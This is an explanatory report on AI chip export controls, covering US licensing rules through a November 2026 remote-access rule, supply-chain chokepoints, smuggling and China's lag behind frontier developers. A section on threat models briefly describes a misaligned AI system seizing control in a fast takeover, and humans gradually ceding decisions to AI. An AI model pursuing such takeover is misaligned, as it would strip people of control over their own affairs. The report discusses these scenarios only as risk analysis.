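# AI chip controls: fewer frontier developers and the risk of concentrated power

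## What chip controls are and what the dispute over them is about

AI chip controls are government rules on who may obtain the specialized processors that advanced artificial intelligence runs on, and the machines and parts for making them. Most are export controls, which forbid companies to send a product to certain buyers or places, or for certain uses, without a government license. The United States issued its first broad set in October 2022, aimed at China, and has revised it several times since. Frontier developers, the companies and state projects able to build AI at or near the most capable level, need enormous numbers of these chips, and only a few firms can make the chips. A government with authority over those firms can therefore influence who the frontier developers are and how many there will be.

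People who expect AI to be dangerous disagree about whether governments should use chip controls to keep the number of frontier developers small. Some argue that fewer developers would mean less reckless competition and a lower risk of war. Others answer that this would give a few companies and governments power that nobody could check.

### Compute, training and running

"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure it in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or in numbers of chips. Compute, data and algorithms are the three technical ingredients of an AI system, and skilled people have to combine them.

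A model begins as a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips process vast amounts of text, images or other data, compare the model's guesses with the right answers, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve the next guesses. Running the finished model, called inference, means using those parameters to compute a response to a user's request. Training occupies a large cluster of chips for months. A single response takes very little computation, but serving the millions of people who use a popular model also takes many chips.

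Developers spend so heavily on compute because more of it has reliably produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute, data and model size grow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Better chips explain only part of this growth, since the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. The rest came from developers buying many more chips.

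Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its 2023 model, in 90 to 100 days, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Training Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s running constantly at peak speed. No real cluster sustains that speed, and at a third of it the number is close to 90,000.

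The computing power needed to train frontier models keeps rising. Epoch AI projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts any chip by its peak speed relative to an H100.

Running one copy of a model may take only a few dozen chips, by the estimate of Sastry and colleagues, but serving all users takes a very large number. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve about a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A shortage of chips therefore limits how many ideas a developer can try and how many copies of its models it can run, as well as the size of its next model.

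### Who makes the chips

Chipmaking starts with design. The leading American designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. According to Epoch AI, Google relies on Broadcom as an outside engineering partner, and Amazon relies on firms such as Marvell and Alchip. The best-known designer in China is Huawei.

None of the four American companies makes its own chips. They send their designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which Epoch AI estimates has about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip fabrication. The industry names each generation of manufacturing process in nanometers. The number no longer matches the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process. The leading AI chips of 2025 were made with 3 to 5 nanometer processes.

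TSMC depends in turn on ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines. These machines shine light through a patterned mask to print circuits onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML has built a commercial EUV machine. Each one contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). An older type, the immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine, focuses its light through a layer of very pure water. With repeated passes, it can print chips down to 7 nanometers, the most advanced that China produces. TSMC reached 7 nanometers in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometer chips.

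ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Low and colleagues use its history to forecast that China will have commercial-scale EUV machines in the late 2030s. The forecast could be off by years, because it rests on a single precedent and a follower can copy choices that the pioneer had to discover. Still, prototypes are weak evidence of a shorter wait, since ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006 and commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype EUV light source, which is only one part of a lithography machine, and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found that its reported performance fell far short of commercial needs and that experts doubted China would have a viable machine within a decade.

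An AI chip needs very fast memory beside the processor, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. Three companies supply this high-bandwidth memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives their rounded market shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50 percent for SK Hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron. The Chinese firm CXMT has reached 10 percent of the wider market for working memory but is not listed among the high-bandwidth suppliers. TSMC then joins the memory and processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging.

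Memory and packaging limited the supply of AI chips in 2025 more than lithography did, though they get less attention. Epoch AI calculated that the four American designers took more than 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging that year, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. A designer short of wafers could therefore outbid a phone maker for them, while one short of memory had almost no other buyers to outbid. Controls at this stage can cut off sales abruptly. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American rules all but closed that market, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

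Finished chips go into data centers. Many data centers belong to hyperscalers, the handful of companies that own very large numbers of them, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

Each stage with so few producers is a chokepoint, because whoever governs it can decide who gets its products. But the chokepoints are in different countries, with ASML under Dutch jurisdiction, TSMC under Taiwan's, and the two largest memory makers under South Korea's. When the United States wanted to keep EUV machines out of China in 2019, it had to press the Netherlands to block the sale.

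### Why compute is easier to govern than ideas

According to Sastry and colleagues, compute differs from the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

AI data centers can be detected because they are so large. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest one it tracks, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI has no government powers and works from satellite images, building permits and company statements. It sometimes infers a site's power from the visible cooling equipment. It estimates that its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder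 to find, and a determined state could build underground. Photographs of a building also don't show what the chips inside are computing.

Compute is excludable because chips are physical objects, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Capacity that one user is occupying is also unavailable to anyone else. A published algorithm, however, can spread to any number of people at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

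Officials can also count chips and look up their speed, so they can set numerical thresholds in rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had crossed that threshold as of February 2024, but Grok 4 was later trained with five times that many operations. Talent can't be measured this way, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control where researchers go and what they think about.

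The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties, since a regulator tracing chips has only a few sellers to ask.

Chip controls could become less effective. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability each year, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites. The most capable models would probably still need the most chips, so control over the frontier should last longer than control over any fixed level of ability. Some dangerous systems may never need many chips. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4.

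Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute governance, if pushed too far, could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They reason that compute is becoming a crucial economic and political resource, so an authority that allocates it gains power over much else. Companies may capture the regulator and use its rules against their competitors. The wrong people could gain control of a remote switch for disabling chips, and a register of everyone's computing would attract spies. Requiring several parties to approve a risky training run stops any one developer from acting alone, but it also gives each party a veto over technical progress.

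As safeguards, Heim and colleagues propose leaving small-scale computing alone, reserving advance controls for harms too large to compensate for afterwards, reviewing the thresholds regularly, and letting courts and inspectors examine the regulator. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial stake in who gets chips. Heim and colleagues point this out themselves and call readers' suspicion healthy.

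### Five accounts of catastrophe

A threat model is an account of who or what would cause a catastrophe, how fast it would happen, and by which steps. Five threat models matter most in arguments over chips.

In a fast takeover, one misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) gains capability quickly and seizes control before anyone can respond. One careless developer is enough to cause this, and it could begin inside a company before any public release.

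People can lose control of AI gradually, without a single decisive moment. In a multipolar race, several developers or states compete, and each is under pressure to cut back on safety to avoid falling behind. They hand over one decision after another to AI systems they only partly understand, until people can no longer take those decisions back.

War between states is a danger even if every AI system obeys its owners. A government that expects a rival to gain a permanent lead may attack while it still can. Automated weapons and warning systems could also turn a crisis into a war before leaders have time to talk to each other.

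Power concentration means that a small group of people, such as company executives, officials or army officers, uses AI to gain power that no one else can check. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but sufficiently capable AI could do those people's work instead.

People who worry about misuse by many actors fear that terrorists, criminals or lone individuals will use AI to design a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The risk depends mainly on how many people have access, and a single developer can give everyone access by publishing an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

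### Ten developers or three

A chip rule that cut the number of frontier developers from ten to three would remove seven possible sources of an accident, along with any check those seven might have placed on the other three.

If each developer had a 2 percent chance per year (an invented figure) of causing a disaster that nobody could contain, and the chances were independent, the combined risk would be about 18 percent a year with ten developers and about 6 percent with three.

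Having fewer frontier developers also weakens the checks on each of them. If ten developers hold equal shares of the world's chips, two acting together have a fifth, and the other eight could outmatch them. If there are only three, two acting together have two thirds. With fewer developers, an alarmed engineer has fewer other places to work, there are fewer independent AI systems to help detect or resist an abuse, and a government that falls out with one supplier has fewer alternatives.

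Both calculations leave out how the rule itself might change developers' behavior. The three remaining developers might take more care because they have no close competitors, or less because nobody is watching them. The other seven might give up, continue in secret with worse precautions, or persuade their governments to retaliate. It also matters where the three are, because a single government could give orders to all of them if they were in one country.

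## How US export rules decide who may buy advanced chips

US export law can cover advanced AI chips outside the United States, even those TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government require a license for exports from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends this authority to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A Malaysian company buying a chip made in Taiwan may therefore need a US license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licenses.

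### Which sales need a license

Whether a sale needs a license depends on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with it.

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The chip is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same, and a designer can't make a chip look weaker by quoting its speed on longer numbers. In October 2023 BIS set the main licensing threshold at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. Some weaker chips also need a license if their performance per square millimeter is high enough, since a buyer could wire many of them together.

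BIS sorts destinations into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

If a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, the company needs a license wherever it takes delivery. A Beijing company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, for example, still needs one.

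BIS and other agencies then review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh each application without presuming they will refuse it. The public has little say in these policies, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear objections before the rule takes effect.

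### From the 2022 controls to the H200 rule

The controls of October 7, 2022 blocked designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The original test covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials put too much weight on data-exchange speed. Manufacturers could understate it, or sell chips whose speed a customer could change later. Buyers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though inefficiently. BIS dropped the data-exchange test in 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

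In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to extend its control of advanced chip exports to the whole world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license almost everywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country. Eighteen favored destinations, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could have kept buying with few limits. Countries under arms embargoes would have remained unable to buy almost any advanced chips. Most other countries would have been in a middle tier, each allowed chips totaling 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

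A company could avoid its host country's cap by passing US vetting. According to BIS's published answers to exporters, chips exported under an ordinary license counted against the country's allocation. A company that BIS approved as a "national" validated end user received its own allocation instead. Chips for a "universal" validated end user, a status open only to companies from the favored destinations, did not count against any country's allocation. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

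The rule never took full effect. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, so exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

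In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing power and better memory, qualifies for case-by-case review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limits.

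The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s at home, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. Military users may not receive the chips or rent time on them. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every China-bound shipment in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the country first.

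Case-by-case review covers only buyers located in China or Macau. A Chinese company could apply for H200s in Shanghai on fairly open terms but would face a presumption of denial for the same chips in Malaysia. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under license by December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The permission therefore adds less to China's chip supply than the 50 percent cap suggests.

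### The November 2026 rule and rented computing power

A company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent one over the internet. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity this way was not an export, and it repeated the advice in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centers could therefore serve customers in places where shipping the chips required a license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called this a path of least resistance for companies that the controls were meant to stop.

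BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for public comment until January 19, 2027. It limits remote access to advanced chips by requiring a license to send them to a data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Officials review these applications case by case.

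"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes about 758 of them to reach that limit. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000. It takes only about 333 B200s to reach the limit.

This limit is low compared with a frontier developer's needs. At a third of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than thirty years to do the computing used to train Grok 4. They could run only perhaps two dozen copies of a large model, if each copy took about thirty chips. The control therefore affects companies that want to offer a finished model to many users, as well as those training a new one.

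An operator can't avoid the limit just by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and work over a network as one system. Computing power is harder to add up across separate operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected centers, and each rental would be below 12,000,000 TPP. Whether BIS counts these rentals together will depend largely on how strictly it defines a link.

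The control also applies after delivery. If a data center in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company, that change of use needs a license. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports. BIS also made assertions about whether such arrangements were legal before the rule, and Morrison Foerster considers those assertions open to challenge.

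BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or posts to show each user of an online shop or social network. It reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police, because the chips that run these systems can also train a language model. A data center would have to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

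Chips that stay in the United States are not exported, so the control appears to leave a Chinese company free to rent them from a data center in Virginia. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

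### Five more countries, and an exception for American owners

The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says chips sent to these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of being diverted to a forbidden buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a less favorable status in the export control system.

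Buyers headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, do not need this license if the exporter reports the sale. This exception applies only to the license requirement for the five countries. An American-owned data center in Malaysia can buy 1,000 B200s without a license, but it needs one if the exporter knows that the data center will rent 400 of them to a Chinese company.

The rule also requires chip factories and the companies that package chips to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer is in a place that needs a license for advanced chips. The change makes it harder for a restricted company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it.

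The rule finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its global system of caps, its worldwide license requirement, several exceptions and its controls on model parameters. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so Washington still has the legal authority to control sales of foreign-made chips.

Few people appear to have decided these terms. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. The rule came in the week of a planned visit by President Trump to China, while officials in his administration disagreed over foreign chip sales, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The administration can quickly tighten the controls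 or, as it did for the H200, relax them.

### Congress moves to write limits into law

The AI OVERWATCH Act, led by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips, and it addresses Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers. An earlier version had a two-year ban, according to *Tech* (2026), a July news report that Banks's office posted.

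The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing in China of chipmaking machines from foreign manufacturers such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. The act would pressure them to support American policy at a chokepoint that Washington does not control directly. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the bill's ban on servicing, so ASML could still maintain restricted machines in China with American permission.

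Supporters want to pass both through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They have added a third measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track chips abroad. In July, Banks secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's version of the defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the effort as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

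By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Leaders of both chambers then agreed to include all three chip measures, but they still needed the agreement of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signaled his support on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

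House Republicans then published the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti quoted its chip provisions the next day in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). The text would require the Commerce Department to refuse every license to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern. A separate provision would cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States.

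The January rule already contains a similar cap, and officials already presume denial for Blackwell chips. The main change would be that BIS could no longer lift these limits itself. It can revise its own rules, but it could not issue a license that a statute required it to refuse. RIA Novosti did not mention the MATCH Act, so the evidence that the bill includes it is the leaders' earlier agreement. The ban and the cap in the December 8 text were still proposals.

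### Whom the rules favor

The rules now sort buyers by ownership as well as by place. For a Blackwell chip, they give the following results, before any further license that a data center may need because of its customers:

| Where the chip goes | American-owned buyer | French-owned buyer | Chinese-owned buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No license | No license | License, with denial presumed |
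| Malaysia | No license, but the exporter reports the sale | License | License, with denial presumed |
| Saudi Arabia | License | License | License, with denial presumed |
| China | License, with denial presumed | License, with denial presumed | License, with denial presumed |

In the five newly restricted countries, the exception favors American hyperscalers. Amazon or Microsoft can expand a data center in Malaysia without waiting for a license, while a local company has to apply and may be refused. A company from a close ally also has to apply, whatever its record. The exception has a plausible security reason, since Washington can investigate and punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But nationality is a crude measure of whether a company will let chips reach prohibited buyers.

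Under the Diffusion Rule, a French or Japanese company could apply for universal status and build abroad without using up another country's allocation. The November rule offers no such status, but it restricts many countries less than the Diffusion Rule would have. Poland and Switzerland, for example, were in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier and would have had caps, but their companies can now buy advanced chips at home without a license.

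The other measures favor different groups. The H200 rule gives American customers first claim on supply while allowing Nvidia and AMD to seek some sales in China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more influence over those sales. American makers of chipmaking equipment already face controls on sales to China, and the MATCH Act would help them by putting similar limits on their Dutch and Japanese competitors.

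For developers outside China, the November rule restricts owning chips more than using them. A Brazilian startup may have to wait for a license to build its own cluster in São Paulo, but it should still be able to rent one there from an American company. It could keep developing AI, although the American company could end the rental.

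## How well the rules keep the number of frontier developers small

Chip controls can keep the number of frontier developers small only if the developers they exclude fail to reach the frontier. China is the main test case. The Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, so outsiders can evaluate these models with the same tests they use for American ones.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

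In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American model on sale. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

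Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind on the same index. Amazon faces no chip controls and owns some of the largest data centers in the world, so having plenty of chips evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer will reach the frontier.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed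 model released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

The three-month figure probably understates how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. American companies also have models they haven't released. Dan Wang's *America and China* (2026), published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months.

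### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The largest smuggling case so far became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two associates. The three allegedly sold servers containing Nvidia's advanced chips to a company in Southeast Asia and arranged for the servers to be sent on to customers in China, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said it had cooperated with them.

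Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that prosecutors accused the men of helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of technology. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Justice Department gave $2.5 billion as the value of the servers purchased in 2024 and 2025, so somewhat less may have reached China.

Assuming a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 chips. At a third of their peak speed, that many H100s could do the computing needed to train Grok 4 in about 140 days. One smuggling network could therefore have supplied most of a frontier training cluster if all its chips had gone to a single developer.

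Other cases provide less evidence about the total. Prosecutors brought a second set of charges within two weeks, over servers allegedly bound for China through Thailand, but Nvidia told CRN that the buyers had failed its checks and received no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). The Singapore company Megaspeed is also part of an American national security investigation, though this doesn't establish how many chips, if any, it diverted. Megaspeed has promised to cooperate and says it takes export law "extremely seriously".

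Chinese companies have gained access to far more chips by renting them abroad than through any known smuggling case, and most of the renting has been legal. Their remote access to foreign data centers amounts to about a million H100s in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report that Avdeev (2026) relayed for the Russian trade site ServerNews. Epoch AI's projection for the largest single training run of the next few years is about 2.5 million.

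That forecast came out in October, before the November rule on remote access. The rule could shrink the trade considerably if officials refuse most licenses. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as divided between making deals with Beijing and enforcing the controls firmly, and expects a result between the two.

### Chips that China makes or bought legally

Legal purchases account for more of China's chips than smuggling does. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. About 2.7 million were chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules of the time. The other 1.9 million were Huawei chips.

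Huawei is still far from replacing Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. Huawei plans to get more performance from each chip, connect many more chips into one system, and improve the software that keeps them in use. Somala and Bye expect substantial progress by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit the most important ways it could increase its output.

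Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates the chip shortage. It is one of the largest in China, with room for up to 286 megawatts of AI equipment. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, so Horinger is held back by a lack of good chips. Harithas warns, however, that China could hide a large cluster inside an industrial site such as an aluminum smelter, and that Americans might learn of a major advance one or two years late.

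### Copying and efficiency

Developers can also make up for missing chips by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Those outputs serve as examples of good work, which saves the developer some of the experiments and expert labor needed to produce such examples itself. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because only text crosses the border.

Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Chinese AI has had three American supports, namely distillation, smuggled chips and rented chips, and that Washington and the American developers moved against all three in November. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro before that, on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the model's scores can't reflect those moves.

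Better algorithms weaken the controls more permanently. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 90,000 H100s and 100 days to train, roughly what Grok 4 would need. Two years later, a developer could train an equally able model in the same time with 10,000 H100s at the slow rate, or 25 at the fast rate.

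Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He writes that if it continued until a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. However, American developers also benefit from better algorithms and can combine them with more chips to train more capable models.

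### How much the controls cost Chinese developers

About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven to one, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The CSIS projection implies a ratio of only about three to one because it counts chips without adjusting for their speed. Neither figure includes the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

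Export controls only partly explain the gap. Chinese developers, especially startups, are short of both chips and money, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* helps separate the effect of the controls from the effect of lower Chinese spending. It tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and it reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. A quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys about a sixth of the compute (4 × 1.6 = 6.4), which is close to the measured gap. On these figures, if the controls disappeared and Chinese companies' spending stayed the same, they would still have only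 a quarter as much compute. They might well spend more if they could buy better chips, in which case the controls reduce their compute by more than this suggests.

Anthropic, in its essay *2028*, calls the controls "incredibly successful", but it competes with the companies they restrict.

### Why a large gap in chips leaves a short gap in models

Matching an existing frontier model costs less than developing it first. A developer at the frontier spends most of its research compute on experiments, many of which fail. A follower already knows that the goal is possible, and it can read published research and study the leader's product. Because it starts later, it can also use better algorithms that achieve the same result with less compute.

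The effect of algorithms alone can be roughly calculated. Suppose a leader has *k* times as much compute as a follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year. The follower can match the leader's current model after *t* years, where *g*ᵗ = *k*, so *t* = ln *k* / ln *g*. With the ratios above, the wait would be:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with the controls (*k* = 6.4) | Wait without them (*k* = 4) |
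|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 20 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 4 months |

By this calculation, the controls add one to five months to the follower's wait. This is based on the assumptions that new methods reach the follower immediately and that both developers use the same share of their country's chips for their best model. Trade secrets would lengthen the wait, while distillation or growth in the follower's own chip supply would shorten it.

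National totals also exaggerate the difference between individual developers. AI Futures Project points out that many companies share each country's chips, with Google holding only about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI between 5 and 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China pooled its chips in one project, that project could come much closer to an American rival than the seven-to-one ratio suggests.

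Even so, the small gap has surprised some specialists. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, expected the difference in compute to widen closed models' lead from late 2025, but it did not, according to a summary of his predictions in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. He adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

Chips matter more directly once a model is finished, because they limit how many copies a developer can run. If each copy takes 30 chips, a company with 700,000 chips can run about 23,000 copies and a company with 100,000 can run about 3,300, even if their models are equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would soon match American ones, but argued that the United States would still benefit more because it had far more chips to run AI across its economy.

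### Is the hardware approach outdated?

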